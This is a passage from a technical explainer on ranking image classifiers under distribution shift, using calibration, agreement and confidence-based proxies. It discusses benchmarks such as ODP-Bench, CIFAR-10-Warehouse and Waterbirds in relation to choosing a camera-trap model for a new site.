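A model can have a low ECE on pooled photos and still be miscalibrated at individual sites. Suppose hares and rabbits are equally common, and the two old sites provide equal numbers of photos. One candidate tells the animals apart only by the ground they sit on, and another only by their shape. Each candidate is equally confident in all of its predictions.

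| | Ground candidate | Shape candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at first old site | 90% | 75% |
| Accuracy at second old site | 80% | 75% |
| Confidence | 85% | 75% |
| ECE on pooled photos | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the two sites' ECEs | 5 points | 0 |
| Accuracy at new site | 10% | 75% |

Source accuracy favours the ground candidate, and pooled ECE cannot separate the two. Multi-domain ECE, the average of the sites' ECEs, favours the shape candidate. A single temperature cannot remove this difference, because it gives the ground candidate the same confidence at both sites. Its accuracy is 80% at one site and 90% at the other, so any shared confidence is wrong by at least 5 points on average.

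Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) prove in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* that, under certain conditions, a model calibrated in several domains at once is free of spurious correlations, including shortcuts. For such a model, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time in each domain. They treat this kind of calibration as a special case of an invariant representation.

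The conditions are necessary. The earlier candidate that combines the ground with the time of day relies entirely on shortcuts, but its multi-domain ECE is zero because its confidence matches its accuracy at both old sites. The third old site in that example, where both cues are less reliable, would reveal the problem with an ECE of 14.6 points. As with the invariance penalties, the result depends on having enough old sites that differ in ways that reveal shortcuts.

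Wald and colleagues propose multi-domain calibration as a substitute for measuring performance on new domains. They report that improving it, either during training or by modifying a finished model, improved performance on unseen domains. This supports using calibration to improve a given model, which is a different task from picking the best of several finished models.

To rank candidates by multi-domain ECE, the group would also have to weigh calibration against accuracy, since a candidate that always predicts 50:50 can again score perfectly. In the table above, the ground candidate leads by 10 points in source accuracy and trails by 5 in multi-domain ECE, but these differences don't determine how much weight each metric should get.

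### A temperature for each photo

Multi-domain temperature scaling, the method of Yu, Bates and colleagues, tries to make one model well calibrated at every site:

1. Find the best temperature for each training domain separately, using labelled photos from that domain.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts this temperature from a photo's internal features.
3. For each new photo, predict a temperature and divide the raw outputs by it.

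The researchers tested ten combinations of network and dataset on domains not used for calibration. The table gives the average ECE over those domains, in points, for four of the ten.

| Dataset and network | No scaling | One temperature | Multi-domain scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | 6.87 | 5.70 | 4.55 |
| ImageNet-C, BiT-M-R50 | 6.32 | 6.50 | 4.30 |
| RxRx1 (microscope images of cells), DenseNet-121 | 24.49 | 13.08 | 5.38 |
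| GLDv2 (landmarks), ResNet-50 | 11.36 | 10.75 | 9.76 |

Multi-domain scaling had the lowest error in all ten cases, though the improvement varied a lot. It should work best when the new domain resembles one of the training domains or a mixture of them.

The objection to ordinary ECE also applies here, because using a separate temperature for each photo doesn't change any answers. If the ground candidate's features also record the vegetation, the regression could learn to give it 90% confidence at the first site and 80% at the second. Its multi-domain ECE would then be zero, but it would still be 10% accurate at the new site. A low multi-domain ECE is therefore weaker evidence against shortcuts after this kind of scaling.

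The method may be more useful when applied before ranking models by mean confidence, if it brings every candidate's confidence closer to its accuracy on the target data. The experiments measured the calibration of individual networks, so they do not show how much the ranking would improve.

### Forty measures on corrupted CIFAR-10 images

*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* compares calibration with other source-only measures across 12,975 finished training runs. The researchers trained three kinds of small convolutional network on CIFAR-10: a three-layer network called SimpleCNN, ResNetV2-32, and Network in Network (NiN). They varied the optimiser, learning rate, batch size, dropout, weight decay and random seed, and for NiN also the depth and width. The shifted images came from CIFAR-10-C, which contains corrupted images, and CIFAR-10-P, which contains sequences of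 slightly changed images.

The 40 measures fall into six families. The researchers computed all of them without any shifted images, using the training images for the calibration measures. They then calculated Kendall's correlation between each measure and the generalisation gap between training and shifted images, among runs that differed in only one setting, such as the learning rate, and averaged the results. The table gives family averages on the ordinary test set and on CIFAR-10-C. A positive value means that runs with lower scores tended to have smaller gaps.

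| Family | SimpleCNN, clean → corrupted | ResNetV2-32, clean → corrupted | NiN, clean → corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | −0.005 → 0.044 | 0.062 → 0.092 | −0.016 → 0.355 |
| Sharpness | 0.054 → 0.034 | 0.126 → 0.101 | −0.016 → 0.172 |
| Gradients | 0.006 → 0.043 | 0.064 → 0.108 | −0.086 → 0.237 |
| Information criteria | −0.031 → 0.026 | 0.007 → 0.062 | −0.085 → 0.133 |
| Model size and simple output statistics | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.008 → 0.016 | −0.013 → −0.113 |
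| Weight norms and margins | −0.055 → 0.002 | 0.070 → 0.029 | −0.048 → −0.037 |

Information criteria are statistical penalties for a model's complexity. Margins measure how far the correct class's output lies above the others.

Sharpness kept most of its correlation on two of the three networks, but that correlation was weak to begin with. Calibration did better on corrupted images than on clean ones, though the correlation was slight for every network except NiN. For NiN, the reliability of the measures also depended on which training setting varied. Many measures ranked runs with different learning rates no better than chance, while more of them worked for runs with different weight decay.

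The researchers also used each measure to choose a run. They scored each choice by its regret in the generalisation gap, divided by the range of gaps in the pool, so 0 is the best choice and 1 is the worst. Their main comparison includes only runs with a training loss of at most 0.01, a limit they had not set in advance.

| Run chosen | Regret, training loss at most 0.01 | Regret, all runs |
|---|---|---|
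| Lowest sharpness × distance from initial weights | 0.132 | 0.071 |
| Lowest sensitivity of the loss to the input | 0.135 | 0.144 |
| Lowest sharpness | 0.144 | 0.243 |
| Highest source accuracy | 0.178 | 0.300 |
| Lowest training loss | 0.195 | 0.292 |
| Lowest ECE | 0.206 | 0.286 |
| Lowest ECE after temperature scaling | 0.265 | 0.358 |
| Random | 0.394 | 0.478 |

In the main comparison, ECE ranked models much better than chance but slightly worse than source accuracy did. It was less useful after temperature scaling, as one would expect if part of its value came from the miscalibration that scaling removes.

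Much of that value probably came from training loss. When a model misclassifies an image, it gives the true class a probability of at most 50%, so its log loss on that image is at least 0.69. A run with an average loss of 0.01 can therefore be wrong on at most 1.4% of its training images. Its ECE and its loss then both mostly measure how far its confidence falls short of 100%. For example, a run that is right on every training image with 99.5% confidence has an ECE of 0.5 points and a loss of 0.005.

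To test whether calibration adds information beyond source loss and source error, the researchers removed the part of the ECE ranking that those two measures could explain. The remainder had a correlation of 0.106 with the gap on CIFAR-10-C, or 0.056 without NiN. But selecting models by this remainder raised regret from 0.206 to 0.307. This comparison reversed when they included all runs, so it remains unclear from the benchmark whether calibration has any value of its own.

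Among runs that meet the loss limit, training accuracy is at least 98.6%, so the gap is within 1.4 points of the error on shifted images and the run with the smallest gap is nearly the most accurate. Without the limit, a barely trained network can have both a small gap and low accuracy. Its weights have also moved little from their starting values, which may be why the sharpness measure that includes this distance did so well among all runs. The first column of regrets is therefore the better guide for the conservation group.

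The benchmark also reports regret at each severity of corruption, again with the loss limit.

| Run chosen | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest sharpness | 0.138 | 0.049 | 0.138 | 0.102 | 0.103 |
| Lowest sensitivity to the input | 0.131 | 0.319 | 0.168 | 0.128 | 0.116 |
| Lowest ECE | 0.153 | 0.348 | 0.240 | 0.184 | 0.194 |
| Lowest ECE after temperature scaling | 0.152 | 0.300 | 0.223 | 0.114 | 0.132 |
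| Highest source accuracy | 0.129 | 0.171 | 0.346 | 0.331 | 0.365 |
| Random | 0.335 | 0.396 | 0.414 | 0.526 | 0.508 |

Source accuracy was as good as any of these measures under the mildest corruption but much worse from severity 3 onwards. Sharpness stayed useful throughout, and ECE beat source accuracy at the three highest severities. Each figure averages only four to ten pools, and the pools differ between severities, so small differences mean little. One such difference is that ECE did slightly better after temperature scaling at every severity, which is the opposite of the main result.

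Labels from a similar shift did not help to choose a measure either. The researchers picked the measure that had worked best on one kind of noisy image and used it to choose runs for the other. When they picked the measure on CIFAR-10-C and applied it to CIFAR-10-P, the regret was 0.196, about the same as always using training loss (0.197). In the other direction, the regret was 0.274, compared with 0.247 for training loss and 0.245 for ECE.

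## Results on synthetic corruptions and on natural shifts

Researchers can make as many shifted test sets as they like by adding synthetic corruptions such as noise, blur or fog to labelled images and keeping the labels. According to Yu and colleagues, earlier studies of performance prediction used corrupted images more than any other shifted data. The conservation group faces a natural shift, so it needs to know whether good results on corrupted images carry over to a new camera site.

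### Why corruptions are an easy test

Blurring a photo of a fox does not change the correct label unless the blur hides the animal completely. Blurring also leaves the type of background unchanged, so a hare photographed on snow is still on snow. A shortcut that works on the original photos, such as using snow to recognise hares, therefore usually still works on their corrupted copies, but it can cause confident errors at a new site where hares live on grass.

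Synthetic corruptions also vary in severity, and confidence and accuracy usually fall together as severity rises. This can produce a high correlation across severities even if the proxy ranks the models wrongly at every severity. In the earlier example of two candidates at three sites, mean confidence was higher for the worse candidate at every site. If the three sites were three severities of blur, mean confidence would still have a rank correlation of 0.83 with accuracy across all six combinations of candidate and severity.

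Severe corruption can also spread the candidates over a wide range of accuracies. As in the earlier calculation, this raises the correlation even if the proxy's errors stay the same size, so the result would not hold at a site where the candidates are nearly equal in accuracy. Severe corruption can also make the proxy's biases differ more between candidates, which cancels the increase in correlation. This probably happened on the very noisy CIFAR-10 images where Deng and colleagues found that ATC ranked models poorly.

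### Ten methods on 29 datasets

ODP-Bench, which Yu and colleagues presented at the ICCV computer-vision conference in October 2025, tests ten methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models of various architectures.

For the ImageNet test sets, the researchers used 109 public networks from the Torchvision library. They trained 19 architectures for CIFAR-10 and 36 for CIFAR-100, three times each. For datasets with several domains, such as NICO++ and the camera-trap photos of TerraIncognita, they held out one domain or group of domains at a time, trained 30 models on the rest, and averaged the correlations over the splits. Because those 30 models are five runs each of only six combinations of architecture and pretrained weights, a correlation there mostly shows whether a method ranks the six combinations correctly.

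The table gives rank correlations for eight of the 29 datasets. "Agreement" is a version of agreement-on-the-line. The dispersion score groups the target images by predicted class and measures how far each group's average features lie from the overall average.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | NICO++ | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-V2 | TinyImageNet-C | Camelyon17 | iWildCam | TerraIncognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
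| Agreement | 0.991 | 0.932 | 0.933 | 0.996 | 0.740 | −0.637 | 0.508 | 0.422 |
| Neighbourhood invariance | 0.818 | 0.929 | 0.790 | 0.845 | 0.530 | −0.513 | 0.540 | 0.355 |
| COTT | 0.990 | 0.965 | 0.839 | 0.986 | 0.839 | 0.668 | 0.618 | −0.062 |
| ATC | 0.951 | 0.970 | 0.933 | 0.993 | 0.617 | 0.296 | 0.669 | 0.370 |
| COT | 0.980 | 0.844 | 0.583 | 0.357 | 0.583 | 0.796 | 0.190 | −0.122 |
| Dispersion score | 0.903 | 0.802 | 0.581 | 0.323 | 0.274 | 0.747 | 0.273 | 0.438 |
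| Nuclear norm | 0.934 | 0.797 | 0.596 | 0.260 | 0.553 | 0.632 | 0.103 | 0.440 |
| MaNo | 0.836 | 0.846 | 0.453 | 0.149 | 0.487 | 0.056 | 0.023 | −0.067 |
| Difference of confidences | 0.884 | 0.742 | 0.556 | 0.958 | 0.454 | −0.506 | 0.341 | 0.282 |
| MDE (energy) | −0.832 | −0.777 | −0.506 | −0.216 | −0.343 | 0.315 | 0.012 | −0.482 |
| Methods above 0.7 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Yu and colleagues count a method as effective on a dataset if its correlation is above 0.7. Nine of the ten methods are effective on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but none is effective on either camera-trap dataset. ATC is the best method on iWildCam, but the nuclear norm is best on TerraIncognita, where ATC's correlation is only 0.370.

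MDE has a negative correlation on 23 of the 29 datasets, which lowers the averages the paper reports for each dataset and uses to sort the datasets. The reported average for CIFAR-10-C is 0.746, but it would be 0.921 without MDE. If its sign were reversed, MDE would be effective on five datasets and have a negative correlation on six.

The paper does not summarise each method across all the datasets, so the figures below are new calculations from its 29 rows. Neighbourhood invariance has only 27 rows because Yu and colleagues did not run it on the two text datasets.

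| Method | Median correlation | Datasets above 0.7 | Datasets below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.810 | 20 | 2 |
| Neighbourhood invariance | 0.790 | 15 | 4 |
| COTT | 0.745 | 18 | 4 |
| ATC | 0.742 | 19 | 1 |
| COT | 0.556 | 7 | 5 |
| Dispersion score | 0.533 | 7 | 1 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.511 | 7 | 2 |
| MaNo | 0.453 | 4 | 4 |
| Difference of confidences | 0.344 | 5 | 7 |
| MDE | −0.402 | 0 | 23 |

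Agreement, COTT, ATC and neighbourhood invariance clearly outperform the other methods. The first three use each model's source accuracy, and the simplest version of agreement-on-the-line cannot improve on the source ranking. ODP-Bench does not include source accuracy as a baseline, so its results cannot show how much these three methods add to it. Only neighbourhood invariance works without source labels, which makes its median of 0.790 more impressive.

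### Corruption is only part of the explanation

Yu and colleagues conclude that current methods do well on synthetic corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts. Their results only partly support this. On the four corrupted datasets, 24 of the 40 correlations (60%) are above 0.7, compared with 76 of 218 (35%) on the natural shifts, excluding the three subpopulation datasets, where nearly every method fails. But 18 of those 24 correlations come from CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. On ImageNet-C and TinyImageNet-C, only 6 of 20 (30%) are above 0.7, which is no better than on the natural shifts.

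Severity may account for some of this difference. The CIFAR test sets include all five severities of corruption, but Yu and colleagues used only the highest severity of the two ImageNet sets to save computing time. They also tested neighbourhood invariance at each severity on both ImageNet sets and found that it ranked the models less well as the corruption got worse. TinyImageNet-C images are also only 64 pixels wide, while the networks were trained on full ImageNet. The low correlations on TinyImageNet-C could reflect the change in image size as much as the corruption, but the benchmark does not separate the two.

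NICO++ is the opposite exception, a natural shift on which nine methods are effective. Yu and colleagues suggest that its changing backgrounds, such as grass, rock and water, cause mostly covariate shift, with little change in the relationship between image and label (concept shift). They cite Zhang and colleagues, who measured more covariate shift and less concept shift in NICO++ than in other datasets of this kind. The explanation would also fit synthetic corruptions, which don't change the relationship between image and label.

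The model pools for DomainNet and NICO++ consist of the same six kinds of model, but only two methods are effective on DomainNet. The choice of architectures and pretrained weights therefore cannot explain the difference in results between the two datasets, though differences in the range of accuracies could.

The explanation fits the camera-trap results less well. A fox has the same label at every site, so concept shift between sites should be small, yet every method fails on both datasets. The methods may fail because the mix of species differs between sites, which is label shift and belongs to neither category. Testing the explanation properly would require measuring each kind of shift on all 29 datasets and checking which one predicts the number of effective methods, which ODP-Bench does not do.

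### The same test set with two different pools

Deng and colleagues also published their comparison in October 2025, and it shares eleven test datasets with ODP-Bench. The two studies' findings on the nuclear norm differ sharply.

| Target | Nuclear norm, Deng and colleagues | Nuclear norm, ODP-Bench | ATC, Deng and colleagues | ATC, ODP-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.939 | 0.260 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
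| ImageNet-R | 0.942 | 0.325 | 0.950 | 0.742 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.839 | 0.135 | 0.828 | 0.503 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.885 | 0.511 | 0.992 | 0.780 |
| iWildCam | 0.876 | 0.103 | 0.835 | 0.669 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.772 | 0.632 | 0.111 | 0.296 |
| Average of all eleven | 0.882 | 0.413 | 0.845 | 0.727 |

The nuclear norm does worse in ODP-Bench on all eleven. Averaged over them, it is slightly ahead of ATC in one study and far behind in the other. On Camelyon17, though, it is clearly better than ATC in both studies.

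ATC's nearly identical results on ImageNet-V2 are less surprising, because under a mild shift it ranks models mostly in order of source accuracy. Tu and colleagues found that source accuracy ranks models well on this test set. On harder targets, such as ImageNet-R, ATC's correlation also depends on the pool.

Neither study tested why the nuclear norm's results differ so much. The most visible difference between their ImageNet pools is that Deng and colleagues included one vision-language model for every two ordinary networks. On such a pool, a score that correctly placed every model in one group above every model in the other, but ordered the models within each group at random, would still have a rank correlation of 0.67.

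This may not be the whole explanation. Deng and colleagues plotted the two groups separately for ImageNet-R and report that the nuclear norm followed accuracy in both. The gap between the studies is also even larger on iWildCam, where Deng and colleagues collected 66 networks that differed in architecture and learning rate.

A wider range of accuracies could not fully explain the difference either. If we treat the rank correlations as linear and assume the biases are the same size in both pools, the standard deviation of accuracy would have to be ten times as large to raise the correlation from 0.260 to 0.939. If it were only 5 points in the Torchvision pool, it would have to be 50 in the other pool, which is possible only if half the models scored 0% and the other half 100%. The nuclear norm's biases must therefore be larger in the Torchvision pool, or more closely tied to accuracy.

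Label smoothing could produce such biases, because it lowers the nuclear norm without making a model worse. If many of the more accurate Torchvision networks were trained with label smoothing or mixup, the nuclear norm would rank them too low, while ATC's threshold would adjust to their lower confidence. This explanation fits the results on ImageNet-V2, where MaNo, which also depends on confidence, reaches only 0.149, but it remains a guess until someone compares the networks' training settings.

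The studies may also have computed some scores differently. ODP-Bench describes the difference of confidences as only the difference between a model's mean confidence on target and source, while Deng and colleagues add source accuracy to it. This could be why the method's correlation on ImageNet-Sketch is 0.480 in ODP-Bench and 0.955 in Deng and colleagues' study. For iWildCam, Deng and colleagues measured performance by macro-F1, while ODP-Bench used accuracy, which gives rare species less weight.

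ODP-Bench shows directly that how well a method ranks models depends on the kind of model. On PACS, ATC, COTT and neighbourhood invariance ranked models better when training started from CLIP weights than from ordinary supervised ones, while agreement worked best with supervised weights. Most methods, though not ATC, also ranked vision transformers less well than ResNet-50 networks. The conservation group should therefore give more weight to results from model pools that resemble its own. If its candidates differ in learning rate as well as architecture, the iWildCam pool of Deng and colleagues may be the closer match.

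### One hundred and eighty test sets for ten classes

Most natural shifts in these comparisons come with only a few test sets. In *CIFAR-10-Warehouse*, Sun, Leng and colleagues (2024) collected 180 test sets for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They made 143 by searching seven image sites for each class in different colours, such as "yellow dog", and 48 of these contain cartoons. They generated the other 37 with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, using some odd prompts such as an origami version of each class. Most sets contain between 1,000 and 6,000 images.

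They used these sets to test estimates of a fixed classifier's accuracy, with 188 corrupted sets for comparison. For each method, they fitted a line to all the test sets but one and used it to predict accuracy on the set left out. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points, averaged over 40 classifiers. "Agreement" is a version of agreement-on-the-line adapted to many test sets.

| Method | Corrupted sets | Searched photos | Searched cartoons | Generated images |
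|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 3.32 | 2.72 | 5.78 | 7.17 |
| Nuclear norm | 3.58 | 4.82 | 7.15 | 5.00 |
| ATC | 3.74 | 4.57 | 9.88 | 7.74 |
| Difference of confidences | 3.81 | 4.63 | 10.10 | 7.86 |
| Fréchet distance | 6.04 | 6.24 | 9.48 | 7.43 |

All five methods did worse on the cartoons and generated images than on the corrupted sets. The searched photos were only slightly harder than the corruptions, and they were easier for agreement. Distance from the training data therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether the shift is natural. Sun and colleagues also found that the cartoons are further from CIFAR-10 in Fréchet distance than the other sets are.

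The order of the methods changed too. For each of three classifiers, Sun and colleagues ranked the methods by error on the corrupted sets and on the new ones. The correlations between the two rankings were 0.066, 0.644 and 0.733, an average of 0.481. For the first classifier, a ResNet-44, the best method on the corrupted sets used the share of images with confidence above 0.9. Its error more than doubled on the new sets, from 3.06 to 6.80 points, and several other methods had lower errors there.

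The ranking of the methods still varies between sets of natural images. Rankings on photos from Google and on photos from Flickr had a correlation of only 0.438, so a proxy that comes first on one natural test set could easily come fifth on another. Sun and colleagues say that the ranking becomes stable only when they average over many different datasets.

In these experiments, the errors of scores based on individual confidences varied much more between classifiers on the new sets than on the corrupted ones, while the errors of the nuclear norm, the Fréchet distance and agreement varied about as much on both. Errors that differ between models can change their order, so confidence scores may lose more of their value for ranking on natural images than the other measures do. This needs a direct test, because the experiments did not rank classifiers and absolute errors do not show whether an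 estimate was too high or too low.

### What a fair test would contain

A fair test of a proxy would include regret and a source-accuracy baseline, which are both missing from ODP-Bench's main results. It should also measure the top of the ranking separately, as an appendix to ODP-Bench does. On ImageNet-A, nine of the eleven models that MaNo placed in its top tenth were among the best tenth, even though MaNo ranked the whole pool poorly.

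The model pool should be public, as ODP-Bench's is, so that others can repeat the test. Researchers should report the range of accuracies and give separate results for groups such as ordinary networks and vision-language models. Separate results would show whether the nuclear norm's 0.939 depended on mixing the two. Researchers should not count several runs of the same recipe as independent evidence.

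The targets should include natural shifts with different causes, some far from the source and some with unbalanced classes. *OoD-Bench* measures two distinct kinds of shift in existing datasets, and training methods that are strong on one kind have limitations on the other, which is another reason to vary the targets. The test can also include corrupted images if researchers report each severity separately. Researchers should choose each method's sign, threshold and alterations before they see any target labels. They should also report each method's worst result as well as its average, because a user has only one target.

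The conservation group can run a small version of this test on its own labelled photos. If the photos come from four sites, the group would train every candidate on three, rank the candidates by the proxy on the fourth without using its labels, and then use those labels to calculate the regret. After doing this for each site in turn, it could compare the proxy's average regret with that of choosing by source accuracy. This takes four rounds of training and gives only four targets, and the old sites may resemble each other more than they resemble the new one. But the test uses the right species, the right kind of shift and the group's own training recipes, which no public benchmark can offer.

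## Models that are confident because of a shortcut

Researchers often use Waterbirds, a partly synthetic dataset of waterbirds and landbirds against backgrounds of water or land, to study shortcuts that mislead on new data. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) reports that in the dataset's 4,795 training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. A model that uses only the background can therefore be 95% accurate on similar images. If it is also 95% confident, it is well calibrated on the source data. It would classify a waterbird on land as a landbird with the same confidence, because the background is just as clear.

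### Four shortcut models and one that uses the bird

Suppose the target contains only waterbirds on land, and the pool has five candidate models. Four classify mostly by the background. They are 10% accurate and 95% confident on the target, and any two of them agree on 95% of the photos. The fifth uses the bird itself and is 80% accurate and 80% confident on both source and target.

If the fifth model's errors are independent of the others' given the true label, it agrees with each shortcut model on

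0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26%

of the photos. Its mean agreement with the pool is therefore 0.26, while each shortcut model's is (3 × 0.95 + 0.26)/4 = 0.78. The table adds other scores, assuming for confidence optimal transport (COT) that three-quarters of the source birds are landbirds.

| | Each shortcut model | Bird model |
|---|---|---|
| Target accuracy | 10% | 80% |
| Source accuracy | 95% | 80% |
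| Mean confidence | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Mean agreement | 0.78 | 0.26 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| COT estimate of accuracy | 81.5% | 47% |
| Class entropy | 0.40 | 0.63 |

Every score except class entropy ranks the bird model last, and choosing any other model lowers accuracy by 70 points. ATC and the difference of confidences would do no better. Each candidate is as confident on the target as on the source, so both methods return its source accuracy.

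Consistency under augmentation would probably fail too, as it did for the classifier that told hares from rabbits by the ground. A crop that cuts off part of the bird may even change the bird model's answer but not the shortcut models' answers. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) found that altering the inputs of a fully trained model changed its predictions far less often on training images that fit the shortcut than on the exceptions. Kumar's explanation is that the model classifies images that fit the shortcut by one shared rule but learns each exception individually. The model has not memorised any exceptions among new photos, so the shared rule probably decides most answers, including the wrong ones.

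Class entropy ranks the models correctly only by luck. When every photo shows a waterbird, a model's accuracy is the share of photos it labels "waterbird", so class entropy is highest at 50% accuracy. A better bird model, with 95% accuracy and 95% confidence, would have a class entropy of 0.31 and rank below the shortcut models.

A target with balanced classes would not help either. If half the photos show waterbirds on land and half show landbirds on water, the shortcut models label about half of the photos as waterbirds, and nearly all of those labels are wrong. Because their predictions are split evenly between the classes, the nuclear norm is higher for each of them (0.95) than for the bird model (0.80). Class entropy is the same for all five models.

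Trained networks are usually less extreme than these. *Confidence-Based Model Selection* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compares an ERM network on Waterbirds with one trained by JTT, which trains a second model with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. The table gives both networks' accuracies in per cent.

| | Landbird on land | Waterbird on water | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land |
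|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 96.7 | 99.2 | 76.1 | 76.8 |
| JTT | 93.0 | 95.4 | 86.8 | 87.6 |

The ERM network is more accurate than the JTT network on photos where the background helps, but less accurate where it misleads. If both kinds of bird are equally common, JTT has the higher overall accuracy only when the background misleads on more than about 26% of the target photos. A network that uses a shortcut can therefore still be the right choice for a site where the shortcut mostly works.

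### Three targets with a single label

ODP-Bench includes three subpopulation shifts, and its target for each is one group that models tend to get wrong. For Waterbirds the target is waterbirds on land. For CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair, it is blond men. For CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, it is women who are ill. These are the rank correlations that Yu and colleagues report:

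| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of confidences | 0.825 | 0.369 | −0.752 |
| Dispersion score | 0.475 | 0.602 | 0.782 |
| Agreement | 0.473 | 0.162 | −0.530 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.449 | 0.498 | 0.327 |
| ATC | 0.219 | 0.392 | 0.052 |
| MaNo | 0.149 | 0.463 | −0.472 |
| MDE (energy) | 0.037 | −0.350 | 0.535 |
| Neighbourhood invariance | −0.194 | 0.027 | −0.786 |
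| COTT | −0.883 | −0.825 | −0.853 |
| COT | −0.960 | −0.922 | −0.786 |

On CheXpert, six of the ten correlations are negative, and five of those are below −0.5. MDE's correlation is negative on most of the benchmark's other datasets, and reversing its sign would make seven of the ten negative here. No method exceeds 0.7 on more than one of the three targets. Each pool again has only six distinct kinds of model, so values between about −0.45 and 0.45 could easily arise by chance, but the large negative values are harder to attribute to chance.

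Yu and colleagues suspect that models are overconfident on certain groups. On CelebA, for example, ERM models learn to associate blond hair with women and confidently classify blond men as not blond.

However, a target with a single label can break some of these scores without any shortcut. COT assumes that the target has the same class proportions as the source. If three-quarters of the source birds are landbirds and every target bird is a waterbird, a model that is always certain and has accuracy a gets an estimate of

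1 − |a − 0.25|.

Above 25% accuracy, a better model therefore gets a lower estimate, and a perfect one gets 25%. This is probably why COT and COTT rank the models almost exactly backwards. Yu and colleagues also attribute the two methods' failure to the assumption about class proportions.

Accuracy itself can be misleading when the target contains only women who are ill. A model that calls every X-ray "ill" is 100% accurate on that target, so the most accurate model may be the one most inclined to answer "ill".

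Yu and colleagues repeated the ranking on single categories of PACS, such as pictures of one kind of animal, to separate the effect of having only one label from the effect of a shortcut. Each of these targets has one label but no strong shortcut. The team tested five methods that do not need a mixture of labels.

| Method | All of PACS | Range over the seven single categories |
|---|---|---|
| ATC | 0.708 | 0.737 to 0.878 |
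| Difference of confidences | 0.657 | 0.671 to 0.829 |
| Neighbourhood invariance | 0.825 | 0.760 to 0.851 |
| MaNo | 0.489 | 0.277 to 0.511 |
| Agreement | 0.909 | 0.677 to 0.916 |

None of the five methods failed as they did on the subpopulation datasets, so having one label is not enough to make them fail. Yu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut plays a key role. This is plausible for these five, but the control leaves out COT and COTT, which had the most consistently negative correlations.

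PACS also has seven classes, while the subpopulation tasks have two, so a model's general preference for one answer probably matters less on PACS. A cleaner control would test the same Waterbirds models on images of waterbirds on water, where there is still only one label but the shortcut works. A balanced set of waterbirds on land and landbirds on water would test the effect of the shortcut when both labels are present.

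Larrea and colleagues ranked six chest X-ray models well across hospitals, on targets that included both sick and healthy patients, so chest X-rays are not unusually difficult in themselves.

### Misleading cues with balanced labels

In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, a newer benchmark study, Mohammad and Younis (2026) asked 30 vision-language models whether a given object was in an image. They varied the share of questions with a misleading cue from 0 to 50%, but the correct answer was "yes" for half the questions at every level. In some tests the cue was overlaid text denying that a visible object was there. In others it was the scene, such as a desk that suggests a keyboard when there isn't one.

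With the overlaid text, confidence-based methods such as ATC had an average regret of more than 40 points at the share of misleading questions where regret was highest. Models that the text misled were still 86% confident on average, compared with 94% on images without it. The labels were balanced throughout, so a one-label target cannot have caused this failure.

The nuclear norm did much better. Its worst result across the benchmark's eight combinations of cue and dataset was about as good as the worst result of Mohammad and Younis's method. This is probably because the cue pushed every answer in the same direction. When the cue is text stating that none of the visible objects are present, a model that relies on it answers "no" to nearly every question, although half the answers should be "yes". In the balanced bird example, the background instead makes the model swap the two classes, so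 its predictions stay evenly split.

Most confidence-based methods still picked the best model when the misleading cue was a handwritten sticker that labeled an object as something else. That model had an error of 11.5%, while selecting by source accuracy gave one with an error of 16.3%.

Chen and colleagues also found that confidence worked on Waterbirds. Their method, CosMoS, adjusts each model's temperature on source data, groups the target images into clusters of about 50, and uses the most confident model for each cluster. The pools they tested contained an ERM network and networks trained to avoid shortcuts. Averaged over the four groups of Waterbirds, CosMoS had a regret of 0.74 points, compared with 2.5 for always using the JTT network and 5.94 for always using ERM. On CelebA, its regret was 1.5 points, compared with 6 for the best single network.

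CosMoS can also choose one model for the whole target by taking the one it uses for the most images. Chen and colleagues tried this on Waterbirds with six JTT networks trained with different settings. For each target mixture, CosMoS picked the most accurate network or one nearly as accurate.

These successes suggest that a shortcut is most dangerous when it leaves confidence unchanged. An ordinary network may use both the bird and the background, and lose confidence when they point to different classes. This could also explain why the difference of confidences did well on Waterbirds in ODP-Bench. In the invented pool, mean confidence would rank the bird model first only if the shortcut models' confidence fell from 95% to below 80%. Without target labels, the group can measure the drop in confidence but can't tell whether it is large enough to put the better model first.

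### Agreement that comes from a shared cue

Models also agree more when most of the pool relies on the same shortcut. *Accuracy on the Curve* (Liang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) trained 500 ERM models on each of six datasets, three of which contained a shortcut. In a typical setup, the majority group made up 90% of the source images but only half of the target images.

Liang and colleagues then compared agreement with accuracy, as Baek and colleagues do in agreement-on-the-line. The two followed almost the same trend when there was no shortcut, but when there was one, agreement was higher than accuracy and so systematically overestimated target performance. They explain that the models rely on the same cue to varying degrees and so make similar errors, which breaks the assumption that their errors are independent.

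This result concerns the level of the estimates, but another finding in the same study shows a problem with ranking the models. When a dataset contained a shortcut, plotting minority-group accuracy against majority-group accuracy produced a curve. Along part of that curve, models with higher majority accuracy had consistently lower minority accuracy.

The ERM and JTT networks above show how this can reverse a ranking. If both kinds of bird are equally common and the background misleads on 10% of photos, ERM has 95.8% accuracy and JTT has 93.5%. If the background misleads on half of the photos, ERM drops to 87.2% and JTT to 90.7%. The simpler agreement-on-the-line estimator preserves the source order, so it would rank ERM first in both cases.

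In a controlled experiment on four CIFAR-10 classes, Liang and colleagues strengthened the link between the shortcut and the label without changing the size of the training set or of either group. The curve became more pronounced and remained curved after the probit transform.

### A more varied pool or an outside reference

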